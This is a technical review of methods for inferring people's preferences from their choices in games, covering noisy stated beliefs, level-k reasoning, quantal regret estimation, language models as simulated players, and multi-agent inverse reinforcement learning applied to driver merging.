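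Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, found a similar reluctance. Their subjects played variants of matching pennies in which one player's payoff for one outcome changed from game to game. The players whose payoff changed often avoided the action with the higher expected payoff when it was more likely to leave them with nothing. The payoffs were chances of winning a prize, so ordinary risk aversion about money cannot explain this. Friedman and Ward explain it by assuming that players value each additional percentage point of chance less than the one before. Some apparent failures to best respond may therefore reveal preferences that an analyst could not have noticed without knowing what the players expected.

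### Noisy beliefs and noisy choices

Friedman and Ward asked subjects for their beliefs several times in each game, without feedback, to see how much the answers varied. They then calculated how subjects would have played if they had always chosen the best response to their stated beliefs, and if they had known their opponents' actual behaviour but still made errors in choosing. Neither calculation matched the observed choices. Errors in choosing mattered more for the players whose own payoff changed between games, and errors in beliefs mattered more for their opponents.

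The errors in beliefs were partly systematic. Opponents of the players with the changing payoff expected them to chase the larger payoff much more often than they did. The players with the changing payoff were more accurate, with beliefs only slightly too close to an even split. Friedman and Ward attribute this difference to the roles, because a player with very unequal payoffs has more reason to think about what the other will do. An analyst who assumes the same beliefs, or the same accuracy, in both roles would then infer differences in values that do not exist.

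Wolff and Folli suggest that the random part of the errors arises because a person has a range of plausible beliefs and draws one from it each time she needs a belief. She may therefore base her choice on one draw and report another. For example, a football fan may feel that her team has a 60% chance of winning and, on reflection a little later, put the chance at 33%, although she has learned nothing new.

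In the main experiment, 55 participants chose among four boxes, trying to avoid the one an earlier participant had picked. They saw up to 360 earlier choices before deciding. About 68% of their decisions were best responses to their stated beliefs, and more information did not raise this share on average. The model can account for this because information that contradicts a person's expectations can make them less certain. In a further experiment, the researchers asked participants about their beliefs again after seven seconds and often got a different answer.

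Random noise in stated beliefs biases estimates as well as making them less precise. Suppose that selfish stag hunters with λ = 1 hold beliefs that average 0.5, and that half of the variation in their stated beliefs is noise. To a first approximation, the line that relates log-odds to stated beliefs is then half as steep, with a slope of 2 instead of 4. It still passes through the average, where the log-odds are −1, so its intercept is −2 instead of −3. The analyst will infer that λ = 0.67 and α = −0.25, and selfish players will look spiteful. If the average belief were 0.9, the same amount of noise would make them look generous, with α = 0.25.

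### Whether to ask before or after the choice

Asking people what they expect before they choose may change how they play. Rutström and Wilcox tested this in a version of matching pennies that pairs of students repeated 36 times. One player in each pair could win 3.80 dollars with one action but only 20 cents with the other. These players chose differently when they had to state beliefs under the quadratic scoring rule. In the published version (2009), Rutström and Wilcox report that the effect appeared only in the early rounds and did not occur with a simple unpaid question about what the opponent would do. The opponents, whose payoffs were symmetric, were unaffected.

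Rutström and Wilcox suspect that the scoring rule made players think about their partners instead of being drawn to the large prize. Without a belief question, players' early choices implied that they expected a favourable move from their partners 89% of the time. With the scoring rule, this fell to 45%, close to the partners' actual behaviour in the first round. The 89% figure is imprecise. If the explanation is right, though, the experimenter measured a belief that the players would not otherwise have had.

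Several other experiments found no such effect. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker report mostly insignificant effects on later choices. Alempaki and colleagues compared their subjects with a separate group who played the same games without ranking earnings or stating beliefs, and found no significant difference. Asking first seems safest when neither action offers a conspicuously large prize.

Asking people what they expect after they have chosen, as Bellemare and colleagues did, doesn't affect their choice but may affect their answer. A player who has chosen Stag may assume that others are like her, or look for a belief that justifies her choice. Suppose she has α = 1 and believes her partner will choose Stag with probability 0.5, which gives her log-odds of 1 for choosing Stag at λ = 1. If she projects her own choice onto her partner and reports 0.8 instead, the analyst will estimate α at 0.25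 and miss most of her concern for him.

Projection doesn't cause this problem if it happens before the choice. A generous player who expects generosity from others and acts on that expectation has a real belief, even if it is wrong. The analyst only has to allow for a link between tastes and beliefs, as Bellemare and colleagues did. They found that proposers' optimism was correlated with their dislike of being behind.

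Bellemare and Sebald (2019), in *Measuring Belief-Dependent Preferences without Information about Beliefs*, looked for signs of projection by estimating preferences without using stated beliefs. They studied reciprocity, the wish to return kindness. In their online experiment, a first player could end the game or let a second player choose between keeping more money and giving more to the first. How kind it was to let the second player choose depends on what the first player expected her to do, so her reciprocity depends on what she believes the first player expected.

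The researchers measured noise using 200 further games in which the second player's choice could not affect the first player's earnings, so reciprocity could play no part. They then calculated the range of reciprocity that would fit the choices in the original games under every possible belief. Estimates that used stated beliefs generally fell inside this range, which suggests that projection was not a large problem. The method worked less well for guilt about disappointing the other player, giving implausibly high values.

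### Stated beliefs as noisy signals

Schotter and Trevino's survey, *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* (2013), concludes that stated beliefs are meaningful despite some problems. That is a good reason to collect them, but not to model them as the exact beliefs behind each choice. Ignoring them is no safer, because the analyst then has to assume what people believed, and assuming that their beliefs were correct failed badly in the dictator game.

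In repeated play, the best alternative to asking players what they expect is to infer their beliefs from what they have seen their opponents do. Rutström and Wilcox found that these inferred beliefs predicted choices better than stated ones, though Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had earlier found the opposite. Stated beliefs are more valuable in a first encounter, because there is no history to infer beliefs from.

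An analyst should therefore treat stated beliefs as noisy signals and measure the noise. One way is to ask each person twice. If the errors in the two answers are independent, a correlation of 0.5 between the answers means half of their variation is noise. In the example with an average belief of 0.5, the analyst would double the slope from 2 to 4 and recover λ = 1 and α = 0. But people may remember their first answer, which would make the noise look smaller than it is.

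Players' stated beliefs may consistently differ from the beliefs they act on, for example because they think more deeply whenever they are asked. Asking twice cannot reveal this difference, since it affects both answers. To detect it, the experimenter can announce the partner's choice in some rounds and work out what belief players act on in the rounds where they don't know that choice. If that belief is 0.5 and players keep saying 0.27, the analyst should not use their answers to estimate what they value.

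## Checking whether estimates hold in new games and after practice

An analyst can test estimates of payoffs, depth and noise by using them to predict choices in games that weren't used in the fitting. Chui and colleagues' welfare forecasts were a check of this kind. But people may think harder or make fewer mistakes in one game than in another while wanting the same things in both. An analyst who cares about values therefore has to check whether the estimated payoffs stay the same when depth and noise change.

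A stag hunter with α = 0.25 who expects her partner to choose Stag with probability 0.8 will choose Stag 73% of the time at λ = 1. If the experimenter presents the same game in a more confusing way and her λ falls to 0.5, she will choose it 62% of the time. An analyst who keeps λ at 1 will estimate α at 0.09 and conclude that she has become less generous. Assuming the wrong depth of reasoning can cause a larger error. Selfish level-2 players with λ = 1 choose Stag 13% of the time, and an analyst who treats them as level 1 because they looked like level 1 in an earlier game will estimate α at −0.46.

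To check for this, an analyst can fit the model twice to half of the choices from the new games. The first fit keeps the old payoffs and re-estimates only depth and noise, while the second re-estimates the payoffs as well. If both fits predict the other half of the choices equally well, the old payoffs still hold in the new games. If the second predicts clearly better, either people want different things in the new games or the model of reasoning is wrong.

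### Whether people keep their level

*On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) tested whether a person's depth of reasoning carries over between games. In the experiment, 116 students played four "undercutting" games and six of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games, without feedback. In one undercutting game, two players each choose a number from 1 to 7. A player wins 10 dollars from her opponent by choosing exactly one less than he does when he chooses 4 or less, or by choosing 4 when he chooses a higher number. Level 1 chooses 4, level 2 chooses 3, level 3 chooses 2, and anyone who reasons further chooses 1. Because one player's gain is nearly always the other's loss, moderate concern for the opponent makes winning less attractive but rarely changes the best response.

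The researchers assigned each student a level in every game, and another level for each family of games as a whole.

| Comparison | Same level both times | Expected if levels were random | Two students keep their order | Two students swap places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two undercutting games** | 58% | 26% | 45% | 13% |
| **Two guessing games** | 35% | 31% | 22% | 20% |
| **Undercutting games against guessing games** | 27% | 29% | 23% | 25% |

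A student's level in one undercutting game helps predict her level in another, but does not predict her level in the guessing games. Even the ranking of two students by level does not carry over to the guessing games. Tests of intelligence, memory and reading other people's emotions did not generally predict levels either.

Some of this instability comes from measurement error. A single guess is weak evidence of a level, and only 14% of guesses exactly matched the prediction of a level or of equilibrium, compared with 49% in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data. The error model classified the rest, and Georganas and colleagues show that it tends to label even random guesses as level 1. But measurement error is a less convincing explanation for the instability between families of games, because each estimate in that comparison uses several choices.

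Georganas and colleagues think that people have several rules of thumb and that the game and its instructions determine which one they use. Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave longer instructions and made subjects pass a test on best responses, which may have encouraged them to reason in levels. An analyst should therefore not measure someone's depth of reasoning in one kind of game and use it for another. Using the distribution of levels across the whole group is safer but can still go wrong, since the share classified as level 0 ranged from 1% to 43% across the guessing games.

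### Thinking harder when more is at stake

Depth may also change for reasons that an analyst can predict. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, treat each step of reasoning as something with a cost and a value. Let c(k) be the mental cost of the k-th step and v(k) its value, which depends on the payoffs in the game. A player's limit is the smallest k for which

c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1).

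A player may play below the limit of her reasoning. If she can reason four steps but thinks her opponent will stop after one, she plays as level 2. If she thinks he reasons further than she does, she plays at her limit.

They tested this with 120 students in Barcelona. Two players each chose a number from 11 to 20 and received that many tokens, worth 5 cents each. Choosing one less than the opponent earned a bonus of 20 tokens, and choosing the same number earned each player 10. A level-0 player chooses 20, level 1 chooses 19, level 2 chooses 18, and so on. In other rounds the bonus was 80 tokens, which leaves this sequence unchanged.

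The researchers divided the students into groups by field of study or by their score on a reasoning test. When students faced their own group, the larger bonus lowered the average choice from 17.3 to 16.8 among science students and high scorers, and from 16.9 to 15.6 among humanities students and low scorers. Science students and high scorers also chose slightly higher numbers against the other group than against their own, as if they expected the other group to reason less, but this difference disappeared with the larger bonus.

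However, the effect of the bonus doesn't prove that students reasoned further. Suppose a player thinks that her opponent will choose 20, 19, 18 and 17 with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 35% and 15%. With a bonus of 20, choosing 18 earns her 27.5 tokens on average and choosing 17 earns 25.5. With a bonus of 80, the averages are 45.5 and 46.5. She should then switch from 18 to 17 even if her beliefs are the same and she thinks no harder, because the larger bonus makes up for the token she gives up.

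A later experiment avoids this objection. In *Reasoning about Others’ Reasoning* (2017), Alaoui and Penta gave students a tutorial on the strategic structure of the game and then had them play against people who had not received it. The payoffs stayed the same, so a student who had chosen 17 only because she expected her opponent to choose 18 had no reason to change. Many students did change when they faced opponents they considered more sophisticated, which suggests that their own understanding had been holding them back. (The tutorial might also have led some to think that the experimenter wanted a different answer.)

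If stakes affect depth, then how far a player reasons depends partly on how much she cares about the outcome, which the analyst doesn't know. Someone who cares a lot about a negotiation may reason further in it than in a laboratory game played for small sums. Assuming that she reasons only as far in the negotiation as she did in the laboratory would then distort the estimate of what she wants from it.

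### Thousands of small games

Most of these experiments use a handful of games, so their results may depend on which games the researchers picked. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, had a computer generate 1,208 games with two players and two actions each. Each game gives each player a separate decision problem, for a total of 2,416. The researchers recorded 93,460 choices by 4,673 people. Each person played 20 games in random order, against changing opponents and without feedback.

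The researchers trained a neural network to predict how often people would choose each action, then scored other models by how much of the network's improvement over random guessing they achieved. Nash equilibrium scored 22%, while a model in which everyone is at level 1, makes payoff-sensitive errors and dislikes risk scored 82%.

Zhu and colleagues then let a neural network set some of the behavioural model's parameters separately for each game. The score rose to 96% when everyone stayed at level 2 but precision, and players' beliefs about their opponents' precision, could vary by game. Letting the mix of levels vary as well added only one point. For predicting how a group behaves in a new game, changes in precision and in beliefs about it seem to matter much more than changes in level. This is consistent with the finding that individuals change levels, because the study compared games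 rather than people.

These models succeed partly because they are flexible. In a game with two actions, a suitable λ can reproduce any choice share, as long as the model correctly predicts which action is more popular. But the researchers tested the models on games left out of the fitting, so the network had to predict a suitable λ from the payoffs alone.

To see what made people's choices noisier, they built an index of each game's complexity. It includes the number of reasoning steps needed to reach equilibrium, how hard it is to compare the two actions, the size and spread of the payoffs, and how unequal the players' payoffs are. People respond less to differences in expected payoff in games that score high on this index. In a follow-up with 500 new games and 1,008 people, players took longer over the complex games (a correlation of 0.23) and felt less sure they had chosen well (0.24).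 These correlations are weak, but they suggest that the index captures something about difficulty as well as improving the fit.

Some of what looks like noise may be a preference, though, because the behavioural models assume people care only about their own money. Suppose one action gives a player 30 points and her opponent 10, while the other gives each of them 25, whatever the opponent does. A player with a Fehr–Schmidt weight of 0.25 on being ahead values both actions at 25 and chooses each half of the time. An analyst using a model without social preferences would conclude that she failed to notice a gain of 5 points, and would estimate a low λ for the game. She might also take longer and feel less certain because she is torn between money and fairness. An analyst who lets λ vary with complexity should therefore include social preferences in the payoff function before treating inequality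 as a source of confusion.

### When people have had practice

Level models describe how people play a game for the first time, and practice can change how they play even if nobody tells them the results. Georganas and colleagues cite an experiment by Chong and colleagues (2005) in which the average level was higher in the second half of 22 games than in the first. The students in Gill and Rosokha's study also moved towards level 2 over 25 repeated games. Once people see results, they can repeat whatever has worked well without reasoning about others. An analyst then needs a method that doesn't depend on a model of how players form beliefs.

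One such method uses regret, which compares what a player earned with what she would have earned by taking the same action in every round. Let a_t be her action in round t, b_t what the other players did, and x the payoff that the analyst wants to estimate. Over T rounds, her average regret is

regret(x) = [max_a Σ_t u(a, b_t, x) − Σ_t u(a_t, b_t, x)] / T.

The analyst can calculate a player's regret for any trial value of x, because the formula uses what the others actually did rather than what she expected them to do. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) proposed using this method to estimate advertisers' values from their bids in online auctions. They assumed that experienced bidders keep their regret low, so the most plausible value is the one at which a bidder's actual bids leave her with the least regret.

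People do not minimise regret perfectly, however. Nisan and Noti, in *A “Quantal Regret” Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, assume only that low-regret behaviour is more likely than high-regret behaviour. They give each trial value a weight that shrinks as its regret grows, and average over all of them:

estimate = Σ_x x·e^(−γ·regret(x)) / Σ_x e^(−γ·regret(x)),

where γ measures how strongly people avoid regret. The larger γ is, the closer the estimate comes to the value with the lowest regret.

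Suppose someone plays 100 rounds of the stag hunt with changing partners, and the analyst doesn't know the value x that she puts on a successful stag hunt. Her partners choose Stag in 80 rounds. She chooses it in 60, and her partner joins her in 48 of those. In the other 40 rounds she chooses Hare, which always pays 3 dollars. Her average payoff is 0.48x + 1.2, compared with 0.8x from always choosing Stag and 3 from always choosing Hare.

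| Trial value of x | Average regret | Weight at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| **3** | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| **3.75** | 0 | 1 |
| **4** | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| **5** | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| **6** | 0.72 | 0.12 |

The value with the lowest regret is 3.75. If the analyst starts by treating all values from 0 to 10 as equally likely, quantal regret gives about 4.1, because regret rises more slowly above 3.75 than below it. The same calculation can estimate concern for others, α. When a successful hunt pays each player 4 dollars, x equals 4(1 + α), so the two estimates imply α values of −0.06 and 0.02.

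The method can be very inaccurate when the same people play each other repeatedly, because the formula assumes that a player's choices don't affect what the others do. In the version of Gill and Rosokha's Prisoner's Dilemma where joint cooperation paid 32, a woman who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner appears to give up 18 per round by not defecting, although he would have retaliated after her first defection. Since defecting would apparently have lowered his payoff by 20 per round, the analyst would have to set α to at least 0.9 to explain her behaviour without regret, even if she cooperated purely for her own benefit. The method is better suited to large markets, where one bidder has little influence on the others.

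### Comparing the estimates with known payoffs

Noti compared quantal regret with five equilibrium methods, using data from an experiment by Selten and Chmura (2008). The experiment covered 12 games with two actions per player and no equilibrium in which players always choose the same action. In each of 108 sessions, four row players and four column players played one of the games for 200 rounds. Noti hid each of the game's eight payoffs in turn, estimated it from the players' choices and the other seven payoffs, and compared the estimate with the true value. The payoffs ranged from 0 to 22.

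| Method | What it assumes about players | Root mean squared error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quantal regret** | They are more likely to play in ways that leave little regret | 2.32 | 81% |
| **Action sampling** | They respond to a sample of 12 of their opponents' past actions | 2.39 | 85% |
| **Payoff sampling** | They compare 6 sampled payoffs from each of their own actions | 2.59 | 85% |
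| **Impulse balance** | The pulls they feel towards each action, after seeing what they missed, balance out | 2.81 | 82% |
| **QRE** | They make payoff-sensitive errors and have correct beliefs | 2.82 | 83% |
| **Nash equilibrium** | They make no errors and have correct beliefs | 3.41 | 69% |

Every alternative had a significantly lower error than Nash equilibrium. Quantal regret had the lowest, although among the four behavioural equilibria, only impulse balance was significantly worse. The behavioural equilibria came close to the truth more often than quantal regret but sometimes missed by a long way, which squaring the errors penalises heavily. Quantal regret probably avoids large misses because it averages over the whole range of possible payoffs, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the middle.

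The comparison also favours some of the behavioural methods, because Noti used the value of λ and the sample sizes that best fitted these same games when all payoffs were known. An analyst who does not know the payoffs could not do this. For quantal regret, Noti used a rule of thumb, γ = 3, and estimating γ from the other 11 games did not change the conclusion. Quantal regret is therefore the safer choice unless similar games with known payoffs are available, in which case the sampling methods look just as good, at least if only one payoff is missing.

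### Language models as stand-ins for people

Testing estimates in many new games requires many human subjects, so researchers have tried replacing some of them with language models given written instructions on how to think or what kind of person to imitate. *General Social Agents* tested this approach on a population of 883,320 games derived from the original 11–20 game. The researchers gave GPT-4o instructions describing different depths of reasoning, and chose the mix of instructions that best matched fewer than 200 human choices in the original game. They then drew 1,500 of the new games at random and had 4,500 people play one each.

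In the average game, the simulated players assigned people's actual choices 1.48 times as much probability as a cognitive hierarchy model did, and 1.54 times as much as GPT-4o without special instructions. To match human choices across games, the instructions had to describe how people reason. Instructions to imitate historical figures or personality types sometimes worked in one game but failed in others.

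This is strong evidence that simulated players can predict choices in unfamiliar games, but the hierarchy was a weak baseline. It was the version by Camerer and colleagues, in which nobody above level 0 makes errors. The simulated players had a smaller advantage over Nash equilibrium (1.38), so equilibrium predicted better than this hierarchy. A quantal cognitive hierarchy fitted to human data would be a harder test.

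Simulated players that predict average behaviour well may also fail to differ from each other as people do. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5 play the game of guessing two thirds of the average. Each size put nearly all of its guesses on one or two numbers, whereas people's guesses spread over several levels of reasoning. The largest guessed 44.44 almost every time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, spread the guesses around the same number but did not produce players at other levels.

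Combining simulated players with different settings raised a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, closer to the 0.200 for people. But a similar spread can come from a very different mix of reasoning levels. The simulated players also did not learn as people do. In a ten-round public-goods game, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the simulated players' average contributions rose slightly at every model size.

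GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 are far behind the best models of late 2026, but more capable models may not play more like people. Teo cites an experiment in which more capable models guessed about 18 on average in the same game, while people guessed about 37. Small changes in the set-up can also change the estimates. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimated GPT-4o's average level at 1.10, but at 0.60 when it could discuss the game with another copy of itself, acting as an adviser, before choosing.

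Before paying people to play, an analyst can still use simulated players to find games in which theories predict different choices. Simulated players are less useful for testing whether a method can recover values. If they all reason at the same level, a method that assumes a single level may recover their payoffs accurately and then fail with people. Their choices also can't replace human data on values, because an α estimated from players told to be "self-interested but fair" partly measures how the model interprets that instruction.

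## Learning reward functions from people interacting over time

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) recovers values from sequences of actions, such as a driver's steering and braking over ten seconds. Each action changes the situation everyone faces next, so people have to plan ahead as well as reason about each other. As in one-shot games, an analyst who misjudges what a driver expected from the other cars will misjudge what the driver wanted, but here the mistake may be repeated at every step.

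### One person acting alone

Suppose a cyclist can ride home by a muddy path in 2 minutes or by a dry one in 4. Each minute lowers her utility by 1 and the mud lowers it by m, so the log-odds that she takes the muddy path are λ(2 − m). If she takes it 27% of the time and λ = 1, m is 3. Her single choice at the fork depends on how she values everything that follows.

More generally, a reward function R says how good an action is in each situation, or state, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The total value of an action includes what it leads to:

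Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + δ × expected value of the next state,

where the discount factor δ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the Q of the best action there. Since these values depend on one another, a computer finds them by value iteration. It starts with a guess for every state, recalculates each value from the states that can follow, and repeats this until the numbers stop changing. The logit rule turns the Q values into choice probabilities, and a search adjusts R until the observed actions are as probable as possible. Analysts usually write R as a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and estimate only the weights.

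### When the next state depends on somebody else

With several people, the next state depends on what all of them do, so each person has to predict what the others will do to calculate Q. Suppose two drivers reach a narrow stretch of road together, and each can go or yield. Going is worth 2 and yielding is worth 0, but if both go, a near miss subtracts s from each driver's reward. A driver who thinks the other will go with probability q has log-odds of λ(2 − qs) of going. If 73% of drivers go and λ = 1, then qs must be about 1, so the inferred safety weight, s = 1/q, depends on what the analyst assumes about q.

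Most early methods assumed equilibrium, meaning that each person's policy is a best response to the others' actual policies. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this approach from two-player zero-sum games to Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), who allowed for noisy choices with a form of quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Early driving studies often instead treated one driver as the leader and the other as the follower. They estimated each driver's rewards separately, as if that driver already knew the path the other car would take.

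The table compares these assumptions with level-k reasoning. Here, a level-0 driver ignores the other car and goes 88% of the time. A higher-level driver assumes the other driver has the same s as she does.

| What the analyst assumes | Safety weight s that fits 73% going |
|---|---|
| **The driver knows that the other will go** | 1.0 |
| **QRE** | 1.4 |
| **Level 1** | 1.1 |
| **Level 2** | 1.5 or 3.1 |

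Level 2 has two solutions because a driver who fears near misses more also expects the other driver to yield more often, which makes going seem safer. With s = 1.5 she expects him to go 66% of the time, and with s = 3.1 only 32%.

Some newer methods keep equilibrium reasoning but drop the assumption that people know each other's objectives. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) infers what each agent wants and what it thinks the others want, much as Ficici and Pfeffer did for negotiators. (The "level-2" in the title refers to these beliefs about objectives, not to two steps of reasoning from a level-0 player.)

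### Estimating each driver's level

Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, let the data determine how deeply each person reasons. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Take trial values for the reward weights and calculate the level-0 policy. A level-0 driver maximises her immediate reward and treats other cars as stationary objects.
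2. Use value iteration to find the Q values of a level-1 driver who expects the others to follow the level-0 policy. The logit rule turns these into a noisy level-1 policy. Do the same for level 2 against level 1, and so on.
3. Go through each recorded interaction and update the probability that each driver is at each level.
4. Change the reward weights slightly in the direction that improves the fit, and start again.

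In the third step, all levels start out equally likely, and Bayes' rule updates their probabilities after each action. Suppose a driver accelerates towards a gap, which a level-1 driver would do 20% of the time and a level-2 driver 60% of the time. If these are the only two levels, the probability of level 2 rises from 50% to 75%, and a second such action raises it to 90%.

The fourth step requires the slope of the fit with respect to every weight. The value of a state involves a maximum over actions, which has no slope where two actions tie, so Tian and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. They then calculate the slopes level by level, in the same order as the policies.

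Their measure of fit also differs from the joint likelihood for one-shot games. For each driver, they average the log-probabilities of her actions at each level, using the updated level probabilities. Apart from a constant, this equals the usual log-likelihood minus the entropy of the level probabilities, which measures uncertainty about her level. If weights leave two levels equally likely, the entropy lowers their score by ln 2, or about 0.69, so the driver's actions must be twice as probable under them to match the score of weights that make the level certain. The method may therefore favour weights that make people's levels look clearer than they are.

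### A test on real merges

Tian and colleagues applied the method to recordings of drivers merging where a lane ends. They used 30 interactions between two cars for estimation and another 15 for testing. The reward had three features: progress, comfort (avoiding hard acceleration) and safety (keeping a distance). To make value iteration possible, they divided positions and speeds into a grid of 250,000 states.

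They compared their method with one that assumes everybody reasons exactly one step and another that assigns fixed leader and follower roles. They then used each method's estimated rewards and model of how drivers interact to reproduce the test interactions.

| Method | Decisions to yield or go reproduced correctly | Average distance from the real paths |
|---|---|---|
| **Levels estimated** | 93% | 10.86 |
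| **Everybody at level 1** | 73% | 17.38 |
| **Fixed leader and follower** | 60% | 24.02 |

The estimated values also depended on how the researchers assumed drivers reason. When they estimated reasoning levels, merging drivers balanced progress, comfort and safety, while drivers already in the lane cared mostly about progress and comfort. When they assumed everyone was at level 1, both groups seemed to care mainly about safety and comfort. When they assumed a fixed leader and follower, the result for drivers in the lane depended on where the search started, with some runs giving a high weight to safety and others to progress.

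Tian and colleagues find their estimates plausible because drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to those without it. But that habit could also come from what drivers expect others to do. A driver who is sure the merging car will brake has no need to slow down, however much she fears a collision. Nobody knows these drivers' true rewards, so the test can only show which combination of rewards and reasoning best predicts their driving. The test also covered only 15 interactions. If each counts once, the three methods reproduced 14, 11 and 9 of them, and a difference of three could easily be chance.

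The researchers also tested the method on simulated players with known rewards, in the driving task and in a version of Pac-Man. The estimated weights correlated strongly with the true ones, but the simulated players followed the same level-k model as the estimator, so the researchers treat the comparison with the other methods as a sanity check. The method assumes that a driver keeps the same level throughout an interaction, but in the traffic data, drivers sometimes seemed to compete at the start for the higher level to dominate the interaction.

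A stronger test would be to apply the estimated weights to a different kind of road and re-estimate only the levels and noise. If the safety weight describes what drivers want, it should predict their behaviour there too.

### Adding distorted risk perception

People may also misjudge or dislike risk, which an analyst can mistake for shallow reasoning. Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, combined noisy level-k reasoning with cumulative prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A probability p counts as

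w(p) = p^c / [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c).

The simulations use c = 0.5, so players treat a 10% chance of the better of two outcomes as 20% and a 90% chance as 59%. Players also value a gain of x at x^0.7, so each additional unit adds less value than the one before.

In the simulations, two people try to leave a room by different doors without colliding. Level-0 players accommodate whatever the other person is about to do, so level-1 players walk boldly, expecting the other person to yield. Two level-1 players therefore often collide. Distorted probabilities make them more careful, because they underestimate the chance that the other will yield. Level-2 players are cautious because they expect boldness, but the distortion makes them overestimate the small chance that a level-1 player will yield, so they collide more often than they would without it.

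A level-1 player is bold here because of the rule assumed for level-0 players. In the driving study, level-0 drivers treated other cars as stationary objects, so a level-1 driver has more reason to be cautious.

The method estimated 25 reward values per person and the parameter c from 100 simulated interactions. It identified the two players' levels correctly in 86% and 92% of cases. The estimated rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.87 and 0.89, compared with 0.62 and 0.46 for a leader-follower method that ignored risk. This comparison does not separate the benefit of modelling levels from that of modelling risk. The simulated players also again followed the same model that the estimator assumed.

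Tian and colleagues' proof that their calculation of the slopes converges also covers only a narrow range of positive rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a smallest reward of 1, for example, the proof applies if the largest reward is below about 1.6. Because all rewards are positive, the model leaves out prospect theory's treatment of losses, which may matter most to someone trying to avoid a crash.

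### Which rewards the data can identify

Suppose an analyst sees two players choose Stag and assumes that they are in Nash equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that this shows only that neither player would gain by switching to Hare while the other chooses Stag. The payoffs when the other player chooses Hare could be anything. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) leaves this ambiguity unresolved and studies how many observations an analyst needs to estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit two players' equilibrium behaviour.

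Noisy choices reveal more, because their frequencies show how much better one action is than another. But under QRE they reveal only an action's average reward against the partner's actual behaviour. In an example by Freihaut and Ramponi, two stag hunters have the same payoffs but different known precisions, 0.5 and 1, and choose Stag 78% and 89% of the time respectively. Because their partners behave differently, the analyst has two equations and can work out that Stag is worth about 3 more than Hare against a partner who chooses Stag, and about 1 less against one who chooses Hare.

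Even then, the analyst can't tell whether the players would rather both hunt stag or both hunt hare. Adding 10 to a player's payoffs whenever her partner chooses Hare doesn't change her own choices, because she can't affect his. This matters to anyone using the estimates to improve people's lives, because the best outcome for a group often requires several people to change their choices at the same time.

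Extra assumptions can make rewards recoverable. Freihaut and Ramponi recover rewards up to a constant if the game is zero-sum and each reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) also studies zero-sum games over time, assuming QRE, rewards that are linear in known features, and enough variation in those features. But zero-sum games exclude most situations in which people care about each other or gain by cooperating.

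Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, deal with concern for others directly. Each person has an intrinsic reward, which depends on the state and her own action, and puts a weight α on the average intrinsic reward of the others in her group. She can therefore help others only by changing the situation they face next, for example by passing a cook the ingredients. They prove that an analyst who sees every person in two different groups can recover α exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. The proof requires that:

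- people play a QRE with the same known precision;
- they know each other's intrinsic rewards;
- α does not depend on whom they are with;
- the two groups lead to sufficiently different chains of events.

Intuitively, a wrong α might fit one group if the analyst adjusts the other rewards to compensate, but the same adjustment will not fit a second group. In simulated three-player games, data from several groups reduced the error in α from 0.35 to 0.02, where 1 is the error of a random guess. The theorem applies better to colleagues who know each other well than to strangers who meet once, because strangers may have wrong beliefs about each other.

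In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study games in which the learner is a leader who chooses and commits to a policy, and a follower responds to it noisily. They prove that in some games, a leader who always uses the same policy cannot learn enough about the follower's rewards to choose well, even from unlimited data. If the leader picks varied and informative policies, the loss from not knowing those rewards shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving the loss takes four times as many observations. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can achieve a faster rate in the hardest games.

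This result assumes two players, rewards that are linear in known features, and a known precision. It also requires an initial exploration phase, whose length grows exponentially with the precision and the size of the rewards. Most importantly, the follower responds to the leader's actual policy, so the analyst doesn't have to infer the follower's beliefs, much as in the stag hunt where the experimenter announces the partner's choice.

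### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

All these theorems assume that the analyst has the right model of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the analyst cannot learn this model from data alone, so it matters how much harm a nearly correct model does. Skalse and Abate (2024) study this question for one person acting alone in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They count two reward functions as equivalent if both rank all policies in the same order.

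A wrong precision does no harm by this standard, since it only rescales the rewards. But if the analyst allows every reward function, even a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a badly wrong ranking. Suppose a reward function gives a woman 9,000 for entering a shop and −10,000 for leaving one step later. With δ = 0.9, the two cancel out, so an analyst who assumes 0.9 could add them to her rewards without changing the predicted behaviour. If her true discount factor is 0.91, they add up to −100, which may outweigh all her other rewards.

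Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how actions lead to new states. This bears on games because, for any one person, other people help determine the next state. An analyst who misjudges how many steps ahead a person reasons therefore also misjudges what that person expects her actions to lead to.

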